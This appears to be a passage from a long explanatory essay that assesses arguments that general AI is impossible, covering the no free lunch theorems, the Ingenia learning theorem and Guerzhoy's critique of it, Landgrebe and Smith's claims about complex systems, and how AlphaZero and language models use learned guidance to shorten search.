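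Each of these predictors does well in a wider range of worlds than the one before, and Laplace's rule loses very little accuracy when the coin is fair. "More general" therefore has a clear meaning for worlds with patterns, even though no predictor does better than the others across all possible sequences. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people can work on the Moon, where none of our ancestors lived, because regularities learned on Earth still hold there.

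Other arguments that people are specialised rely on particular tasks. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. Software can predict from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, and can recover passwords from the sound of typing. Yampolskiy argues that people without computers could not learn these tasks and so are not general. In later work, Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited city.

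Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, imagines a surgeon scrambling the roughly one million fibres of a newborn's optic nerve in a fixed random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. The visual cortex is suited to input in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the image. That inductive bias makes ordinary vision easy to learn and scrambled vision very hard.

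These are good reasons to think the unaided brain has blind spots, but people with tools can get round many of them. People wrote the software that reads retinas. An engineer who recorded signals from the scrambled fibres could work out which fibres belonged together, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness. The engineer could then build a device to put the signals back in order.

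Yampolskiy's conclusion also does not support the view that AGI is impossible. He defines AGI as the same thing as superintelligence, which he regards as a real danger. He mistakenly adds that an AI able to choose among many algorithms would escape the no free lunch theorems. The theorems cover such an AI because a rule for choosing among methods is itself a method, as Wolpert's two scientists illustrate.

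### Generalists and specialists

LeCun has since developed his view with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). It argues that people overrate human generality because they cannot see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program plays far better. The paper also puts the theorem in terms of resources. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. On this view, different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry.

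The argument about energy holds if the system has to learn each task separately. When tasks share structure, learning one can reduce the energy needed for others, as learning to read helps with both history and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve performance, but point out that it can also harm it when the tasks compete for the same parameters. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the system, and cannot be determined from the theorem.

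An older post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, shows what would follow if generality took a great deal of effort to build. Suppose an AI's social, spatial and scientific abilities are each scored up to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. If scores of 10, 10 and 10 take as much effort to build as 100, 5 and 5, the specialist has a power of 2,500 and the generalist only 1,000. These numbers illustrate a possibility and are not measurements, and the post's author still thought general intelligence was achievable.

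Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't do. This goal is more demanding than AGI as most people define it. They object to the word "general" and to the hope that one model will do everything, so their argument is no reason to expect machines to stay below human ability.

### Dembski's search for a search

William Dembski, a mathematician known for defending intelligent design (the view that living things show signs of a designer), uses the theorems to distinguish human from machine intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, he argues that AI always solves a search problem that someone else has specified. A chess program searches for good moves and a medical program for a diagnosis. In his view, even a library of every such program would not be intelligent, because something would still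 have to recognise each new problem and choose the right program for it. Dembski calls this a "search for a search" and sees no sign that anyone knows how to automate it, though he does not claim a strict proof that automating it is impossible.

Dembski draws mathematical support from the no free lunch theorems and from "conservation of information", a set of results he developed with the engineer Robert Marks. To illustrate one of these results, suppose a blind search has one chance in a million of finding its target, and a better search has one chance in two. If the average search is no better than the blind one, at most two searches in a million can be as good as the better one. Picking a search at random and then running it therefore gains nothing, since two in a million times one half is one in a million. Dembski and Marks conclude that finding a good search takes as much information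 as the search saves.

Dembski first used the theorems against evolution, arguing in *No Free Lunch* (2002) that natural selection could not produce complex organisms unless an intelligence supplied the information. Wolpert wrote in a review that Dembski's treatment of the theorems was "written in jello", meaning too vague to assess. In 2007 the mathematician Olle Häggström and the geneticist Joe Felsenstein each objected to weighting all functions equally. If that weighting applied to DNA, changing a single letter would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. In fact organisms survive most single mutations, so similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, and natural selection can make use of that similarity.

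The same objection applies to machines. The calculation about finding a good search assumes that someone picks the search blindly, but gradient descent uses the model's errors on examples, and those examples carry information from the world. If the calculation ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule it out in people, unless human thought is something other than computation. Dembski believes it is, but the theorems provide no evidence for this.

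Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. Dembski called machine translation a dud and noted that a chess program would make illegal moves if knights and bishops swapped roles. In 2020 DeepMind trained AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess, and it learned each from the rules alone. Language models now translate, write programs and answer medical questions without a separate program for each job. But people supplied the rules of AlphaZero's games and still set most of the tasks language models do, so Dembski's remark about who specifies the problem has held up better than his remark about choosing a method.

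### What "general" has to mean

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, defends the concept by pointing to what people have done with brains that evolved for other purposes. People now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales in machines they designed. Generality in this sense comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess, but later versions of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo also mastered chess and Atari video games.

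One proposal on the website is to judge a system by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. A newcomer to a town who memorises the way to the shops may get there quickly, but one who studies a map can also find places they have never visited. According to the website, nobody has turned this idea into a formal theory.

General intelligence may not be measurable on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe it as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. Any overall score depends on how much weight each goal and environment gets, and they see no neutral way to choose the weights. An AI may surpass people at some tasks and fail at others that almost anyone can do. On this view, general intelligence is real, but there is no exact point at which a machine acquires it.

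In December 2025 LeCun argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence made no sense as a concept, because people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory), which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He answered LeCun's point that people are bad at chess by saying that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

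Goldfeder and colleagues respond that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides have a point, because Hassabis's claim about Turing machines concerns what is possible in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues' claim concerns what is possible with realistic resources. Neither standard helps much in deciding whether a machine has general intelligence. An old laptop with unlimited memory would meet the first, since it could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. With realistic resources, no person or machine can handle most possible problems, because most have no pattern to find.

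Whether AGI is achievable is worth asking only if the definition does not already decide the answer. "General" therefore has to mean something between these extremes. A general system can learn, with realistic time, data and energy, the range of intellectual tasks that people can learn, including tasks for which nobody specifically prepared it. Comparisons also have to treat tools the same way for people and machines, because much of what people can do depends on pencils, instruments and computers. People are general in this sense, and the no free lunch theorems do not rule out a machine that is too. A proof that machines cannot match people would have to address the particular tasks that people can learn, as van Rooij and colleagues try to do with Dr. Ingenia.

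## Proofs that a mind cannot be learned or modelled

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove a limit that applies to machines but not to people. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their published theorem about learning that no method can turn samples of human behaviour into a human-like program in a realistic time. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that no mathematical model can capture a mind.

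### The learning problem

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues is called the Ingenia theorem, after their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. It treats human behaviour as a collection of pairs. Each pair consists of a situation *s*, such as a question someone asks, and a behaviour *b*, such as a reply, both written as strings of bits. Dr. Ingenia can draw pairs at random from a distribution *D*, which covers the possible situations and what people do in them. The task is to find a program, no longer than *K* bits, for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

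Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a random situation. *A*(*s*) is the algorithm's output in situation *s*, and *B*ₛ is the set of things people might do in that situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, human-like or not, and vertical bars give the size of a set. So |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the score a program would get by picking behaviours at random. *n* is the length of a situation's description in bits, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat chance.

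The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, but it can't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. For large enough *n*, it has to stay above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed power *d*. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find a suitable program with probability at least δ(*n*), which must meet the same condition. For example, suppose a quarter of all possible behaviours are human-like in any situation, and both ε and δ are 1/*n*². When *n* is 100, a method passes if one attempt in 10,000 yields a program that is right 25.01% of the time.

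Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They let Dr. Ingenia use any type of program at least as expressive as a simple neural network. Their result holds even if the program would run quickly, so the difficulty is in finding it. They deliberately made the problem easier than any real engineer's, reasoning that if this version is intractable, the real one must be too.

### How the proof works

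A problem is intractable if no fast method solves it. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here someone gets random samples of the form (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. They also get a length *k* and a promise that one of these statements is true:

- Some fast program no longer than *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
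- No program of that length, fast or slow, predicts *y* correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

They have to decide which. The extra term in the second statement is negligible for large *n*. If *c* is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, it is about 10⁻³⁰, whereas 1/*n*² is 10⁻⁸.

It is hard to tell bits that can be predicted perfectly from bits that can only be guessed. A simple rule can produce bits that look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as a good cipher does, and there are around 2ᵏ programs of k bits to check. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

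Now suppose someone has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and the matching *y* as the human-like behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method on the samples to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh samples and record how often it predicts *y*.
4. Repeat many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none beats chance.

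If a perfect program exists, the learning method will sometimes find one that beats chance. If each run has a 1% chance of finding a program that is right 51% of the time, a thousand runs will all fail only about once in 23,000 attempts. A million fresh samples are enough to tell 51% from 50%. If no short program beats chance, the method can't return one. So the procedure is fast and almost always gives the right answer. But most computer scientists assume that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for methods that make random choices. Under that assumption, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so AI-by-Learning has none either.

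### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that learning human-like behaviour would take astronomical resources as situations approached the complexity of real life. They conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades would be a "decoy", which seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They say the same of models of single broad abilities, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because anyone who could quickly model and join the parts could quickly model the whole.

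They argue mainly against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say anyone who makes this claim would have to prove both that a fast procedure for building AGI exists and that they have it. They don't claim that AGI is impossible in principle.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They warned against replacing human participants in experiments with AI systems, and wrote that the sun would die before machine learning produced AGI. In a preprint of the article, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour reliably, but allowed in a footnote that the systems may mimic people on clearly bounded tasks. In the published version, they changed the wording to "cannot realistically" and limited the claim to behaviour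 across many domains.

Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it could not support a forecast about the sun or about the next few decades, because it describes how the work grows as *n* increases but not how large *n* must be before the work becomes impractical. SAT solvers, for example, regularly solve large instances of an NP-hard problem.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In a 2026 critique in the journal that published the theorem, Guerzhoy objects that *D* changes meaning partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the learning problem, *D* is the distribution of what people do in different situations. In the proof, *D* comes from Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any polytime-sampleable distribution, meaning any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples.

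Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a method that could learn human behaviour and nothing else. Step 2 of the procedure would give the method pairs that have nothing to do with people, and the method might fail even when a perfect program exists. If it did, the procedure would give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, so the method would not contradict Hirahara's result. The proof rules out only a method that works for every polytime-sampleable distribution. The appendix to the theorem requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof is valid, but it is no longer about learning human behaviour.

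Guerzhoy shows the flaw in this proof by applying it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The only fact about people the proof uses is that a fast program could generate the samples, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct label for a photograph" doesn't change the mathematics. If the proof were valid, no method could learn to classify ImageNet, but a neural network did so in 2012.

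Guerzhoy adds an example that is certainly easy, learning to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A program only has to average the brightness of the pixels, but the same proof would imply that this task is intractable too. The example addresses the objection that classifying ImageNet could really be intractable and engineers somehow managed it anyway.

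There is also reason to think human behaviour is not one of the hard distributions, because the formal standard is so low that a program can meet it without learning anything. Suppose a program answers every question with "I don't know", and that this is a natural answer to one question in a hundred. Letters typed at random almost never form something a person would say, so the program beats chance by about one percentage point, and nothing suggests that this margin would vanish as the questions got longer. The program therefore meets the standard, although van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems produced in practice fail to meet even that. They could set a higher standard, but they would then need to prove that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn to that standard.

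### Obstacles to repairing the proof

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. Human behaviour is varied, but it is too structured to count as almost arbitrary, a suggestion Guerzhoy considers. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and people rarely produce strings of characters that break every rule of grammar.

The closest thing to a reply is a point that, according to Guerzhoy, is implied by both the paper presenting the theorem and an online post by van Rooij: it matters that the proof covers only polytime-sampleable distributions, meaning those a fast program can generate samples from. A mind that works in a realistic time would produce behaviour of that kind, but so would many programs that behave nothing like humans. A fast program can print gibberish, or scramble its input with a cryptographic hash function,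 which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour includes anything that hard to learn. The 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest repeats the theorem's conclusion without discussing the objection.

Perhaps only part of human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, so some of the samples might record somebody computing a very complicated function by hand. Guerzhoy points out that people have small working memories and would need pen and paper for this. If the samples include what they write down, a learner can study the intermediate steps, which may make the problem easy. If the samples leave out the working, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, if a spy encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers and uses each number only once, neither a machine nor another person could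 learn to predict the encrypted messages. Repairing the proof would require finding behaviour that no machine can learn and that also matters to intelligence.

The remaining obstacle is inductive bias. The no free lunch theorems rule out a bias that helps with every problem, but a particular bias could still suit human behaviour very well, as the bias of convolutional networks suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a bias, but knows of no proof that they can't.

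If thinking is computation, then some program generates human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its samples and simply printed that program would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost instantly. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists, and a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, known or unknown. A theorem that AI-by-Learning is intractable therefore can't be about the single distribution that people produce. It has to be about a large family of possible distributions, and the human one may be easy to learn even if others in the family are hard.

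Children learn to behave like the people around them in less than twenty years, using brains whose biases evolved. If brains are computers, at least one method of learning human behaviour works in a realistic time. Engineers would still have to work out how to build it, and children also get feedback by talking to people and trying things out.

### What remains proved

Guerzhoy (2026) states in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions about complexity, there are functions that a fast program can sample but no system like today's language models can learn. Computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning.

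The result does not establish a minimum difficulty for Dr. Ingenia's real task. Perfect data make the formal problem easier than the real one, but it may also be much harder because a solution must handle every distribution. Guerzhoy has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

Guerzhoy also argues from the fact that people exist. If physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language, and no physical process can do this in a realistic time unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such luck. This argument is weaker than the objection to the proof. As with Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of evolution, only planets where the search succeeded have observers. P ≠ NP describes how work grows over infinitely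 many cases, so even if it is true, one success on one planet needn't have required special luck. Evolution also didn't produce people by studying samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't refute a theorem about learning from samples.

### Minds as complex systems

In an October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith defend the thesis of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers execute algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models, so if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the system does. Their argument doesn't rely on counting candidates or on running times.

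Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations, from complex systems. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts, and have no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith count both human beings and the environment in which people act as complex systems. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and conclude that no program can hold an open-ended conversation or adapt to new situations as people do.

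Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They accept that partial models exist, and count language models among them, but they believe that intelligence needs the whole system. Their evidence is that mental illness and drugs impair thinking even though they disturb only some of the brain's processes.

### Ergodicity and a misleading bet

The mathematical core of their argument is that minds are not ergodic. A system is ergodic if its possible states do not divide into separate regions that it can never leave. More exactly, let *T* be the rule that moves the system forward one step. A set of states is invariant if *T* never takes the system into it or out of it. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that, in such a system, the long-run average of a quantity *f* along a single history equals its average over all possible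 states:

(1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] → E[*f*] as *n* grows

Here *x* is the starting state and E[*f*] is the average over all states. For example, one person who rolls a die a million times gets about the same average, 3.5, as a million people who roll once each. But if each person instead gets a coin with either two heads or two tails, about half the flips across the group come up heads, while any one person sees only heads or only tails, however long they flip.

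Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble is equally likely to multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But over many rounds a single player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A typical player's wealth is therefore multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%.

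After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 and won exactly half the time has 52 cents. The average over all possible outcomes is about $13,000, because a few very lucky players win enormous sums. Only about one player in seven comes out ahead.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples, and engineers use that average to estimate its error on future cases. The estimate is sound if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. In a non-ergodic world, they argue, the distribution keeps changing, so good results so far don't guarantee good results later.

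The gamble is very easy to model, however. A few lines of code can simulate it, and a learner given data from enough rounds would find both factors and how often each occurs. A system can therefore be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such recurring patterns. Their conclusion then depends on the separate claim that minds have too few patterns for a model to use.

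They also treat non-ergodicity as the same thing as a changing distribution. In the example of the two-headed and two-tailed coins, the distribution never changes, and anyone who samples enough people will learn it completely. Distributions do change in real life, and models make mistakes when this happens. But having no guarantee that a model will work doesn't prove that it will fail, and people have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past either.

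Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they say the human brain has this ability. They also hold that nobody can model those processes mathematically. Together, these claims imply that a physical system can act well in a changing world without a mathematical model that predicts how the world will change. They would need a further argument to show that a machine can't do the same.

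### Simulating a brain

A common reply to arguments like theirs is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. One version uses the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that this shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function, whereas the relation between what people encounter and what they do keeps shifting.

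A stronger version uses a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to Deutsch, a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, it could simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs the equations that govern the system and its exact starting state. For a brain, this would mean measuring the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, which nobody can do. They also say that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events, so it would not predict what happens in an open environment.

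The difficulty of measurement is a serious problem for copying a brain particle by particle. But it limits what people can find out, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that their position is compatible with simulating a brain being possible in principle. Despite the word "impossible", this part of their case is about whether people could realistically build AGI.

The point about a single course of events doesn't count against AGI, because a human life is also a single course of events. A simulated brain that could converse, learn and solve problems would be generally intelligent even if it predicted the future no better than people do.

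They make the same mistake in a passage Rapaport quotes from their book, where they warn that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". In weather models, small errors do grow so quickly that a forecast for a particular afternoon next month is useless, but the models still produce realistic storms. Similarly, an approximate model of a person might soon have different thoughts from that person's but still be able to think.

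### Whether an ability needs a brain

Rapaport thinks the book's weakest point is its premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Emulating a system means reproducing its behaviour by the same steps, while simulating it, in Rapaport's sense, means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any convenient steps. For example, two programs can both alphabetise a list of names while comparing and moving the names in different ways. Most AI researchers want only to simulate human intelligence. They don't need to match any particular person, because people's abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

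The evidence from drugs and illness does not support the premise, because it shows only that a brain needs its parts, not that everything with the same abilities needs them. A bird can't fly without its flight feathers, but aeroplanes fly without any. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making a similar point in 1977: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Rapaport also objects to the book's standard of accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Every model leaves things out, including the picture of the world in a person's head, and anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. A hot-air balloon pilot, for example, can ignore the individual atoms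 of the air inside the balloon.

Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as an example of real mathematical impossibility. The problem is to tell in advance whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that a program able to do this would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about minds. They appeal to the opinions of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to rule out new mathematics.

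Their definition also makes part of the argument circular. Rapaport notes that they almost define complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to predict reliably. If the brain is complex in that sense, it follows at once that nobody can predict it reliably, but not that a machine can't have the same abilities. Rapaport compares their case to arguing that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do.

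Landgrebe and Smith could answer that conversation is different from flying, because only a mind can keep up with another mind. In their 2022 book, they argued that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Rapaport wrote in 2023 that it arguably did give appropriate responses, though without understanding them. Whether or not it understood anything, it had learned from text without needing a model of the brain.

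Landgrebe and Smith now add that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, so data for training a machine in it could never exist. This is a fair objection to learning everything from text. But people learn to ride a bicycle by trying, and a machine can also collect data from its own attempts.

They also reject high benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence, while conceding that faulty benchmarks wouldn't prove their own thesis. They predict that tests with genuinely new material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols missing from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, since people constantly give language models paragraphs that nobody has written before and get sensible answers. If the prediction is about situations that differ much more deeply from the training data, only experiments can settle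 it.

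## How learned guidance shortens a search

No chess program can examine all 10¹²³ possible games, but a program can learn which ones are worth examining. If it learns which moves look promising and considers only the best three of its 35 moves at each turn, an 80-move game leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, which is still too many. It can also learn to estimate who is winning, so that it can stop after ten moves instead of playing to the end. Three choices over ten moves lead to 59,049 final positions. At 80,000 positions a second, a program can examine them in under a second, while all 35 choices over ten moves would take it about 1,100 years.

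Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can discard the best move. A program may skip a strong move because it looks bad at first, or wrongly evaluate the position where it stops searching. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, therefore let the search override their learned estimates.

### How the search picks a move

Both programs use a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each legal move, which is higher for moves that look more promising. The second is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

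The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of positions through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes the estimate in the average for every move that led there.

At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

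*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average estimate from earlier simulations that tried the move. The rest is an exploration bonus. *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The bonus is large for moves with a high *P*(*a*) and shrinks as the program tries them.

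Suppose *c* is 1, and the program has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves.

| Move | Network's probability | Times tried | Average estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 76 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.178 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | −0.30 | 0.200 | −0.100 |

Move A has the best average, but the program tries B next because it has explored B much less. If this simulation ends in a poor position, estimated at −0.4, B's average drops to 0.029 and its total to 0.166, so the next simulation goes to A. C has the largest bonus, but not enough to make up for its bad results so far.

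Because *Q* is an average, one wrong estimate has little effect on it. Alpha-beta search instead passes the value of a single final position all the way up the tree, so an error in that value is not averaged out. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this is why the averaging search suits a neural network, whose estimates are sometimes badly wrong.

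### Learning without human games

The search also produces the network's training data. If the search in the example stopped after 101 simulations, moves A, B and C would have received 75%, 21% and 4% of the visits, compared with the 60%, 30% and 10% the network had given them. Training adjusts the network's percentages towards the search's, so that next time it immediately proposes what the search took 101 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better proposals and can improve on them again.

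The network's estimate of the result needs a different target. The program plays both sides of a game to the end, and the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. Gradient descent then reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here *v* is the network's estimate, *p*(*a*) is its probability for move *a*, and π(*a*) is the search's share of visits to that move. The first term is zero when the estimate equals the result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The result matters because it comes from outside the program. Without it, the network and the search could go on confirming each other's mistakes.

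AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way, starting from random play and using no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, running 1,600 simulations for each move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

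Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network improved faster at first and was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

A larger version, trained for 40 days, was rated both with and without search. With search and five seconds a move, its rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055. Search therefore added 2,130 points. The network was already very strong on its own, with a rating slightly below that of the first AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

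AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. With a minute for each move, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million.

Evaluating a position with AlphaZero's large network took far more work than using Stockfish's formula, so AlphaZero did not necessarily do less computing. It also ran on specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of these chips generating games. One chip would have taken more than two years to generate as many. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their program, combining learned estimates with a very fast search.

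AlphaZero examined almost none of the search space in chess. It trained on 44 million games, with 800 simulations a move. If a game lasts 100 moves, that is about 3.5 trillion positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at 10⁴⁷, so AlphaZero examined roughly one in 3 × 10³⁴. What it learned carried over to positions it had not examined because chess has patterns, such as a queen usually being worth more than a knight, wherever they stand.

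These results count against premise 2 of the argument, that hard problems are too large to search, as a general claim about machines. They also show that a machine can do without inherited solutions, at least in a board game. AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own, and AlphaGo Zero settled on some corner sequences in Go that professionals had not known.

Silver and colleagues list what people still supplied to AlphaZero: a network layout that matches the board, the typical number of legal moves, a limit on the length of games, and the rules. The rules mattered most, because the program used them to determine what position each move would lead to, when a game was over and who had won. It could play about 1,400 practice games a second. The rules gave it a perfect simulator and a perfect measure of success, and few problems outside games come with either.

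### Language models as searchers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible passages of 20 tokens. The model makes this space manageable by giving each possible next token a probability, much as AlphaZero's network does for moves. But the language model learned these probabilities mostly from human writing.

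A model can use more computation on a hard problem by reasoning at length before it answers, which lets it try an approach, reach a contradiction and go back. It can also make many separate attempts. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including a right answer, but something must then pick it out. Where an automatic check exists, developers can also train the model on the attempts that pass, just as AlphaZero was trained on the results of its own searches.

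The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, shows how much learned guidance has shortened searches. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as reflecting a shape across a red line, then apply it to a new grid. The answer must be exactly right, and the solver gets two tries. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 10-by-10 grid using ten colours, so a random guess has almost no chance of being right.

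However, a solver can check a proposed solution against the example pairs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved half of a public set of puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, so making about 170 times as many attempts roughly halved the failures.

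Costs then fell quickly. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) put the more expensive o3 run at $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for under $12 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of this 390-fold fall to running fewer attempts in parallel.

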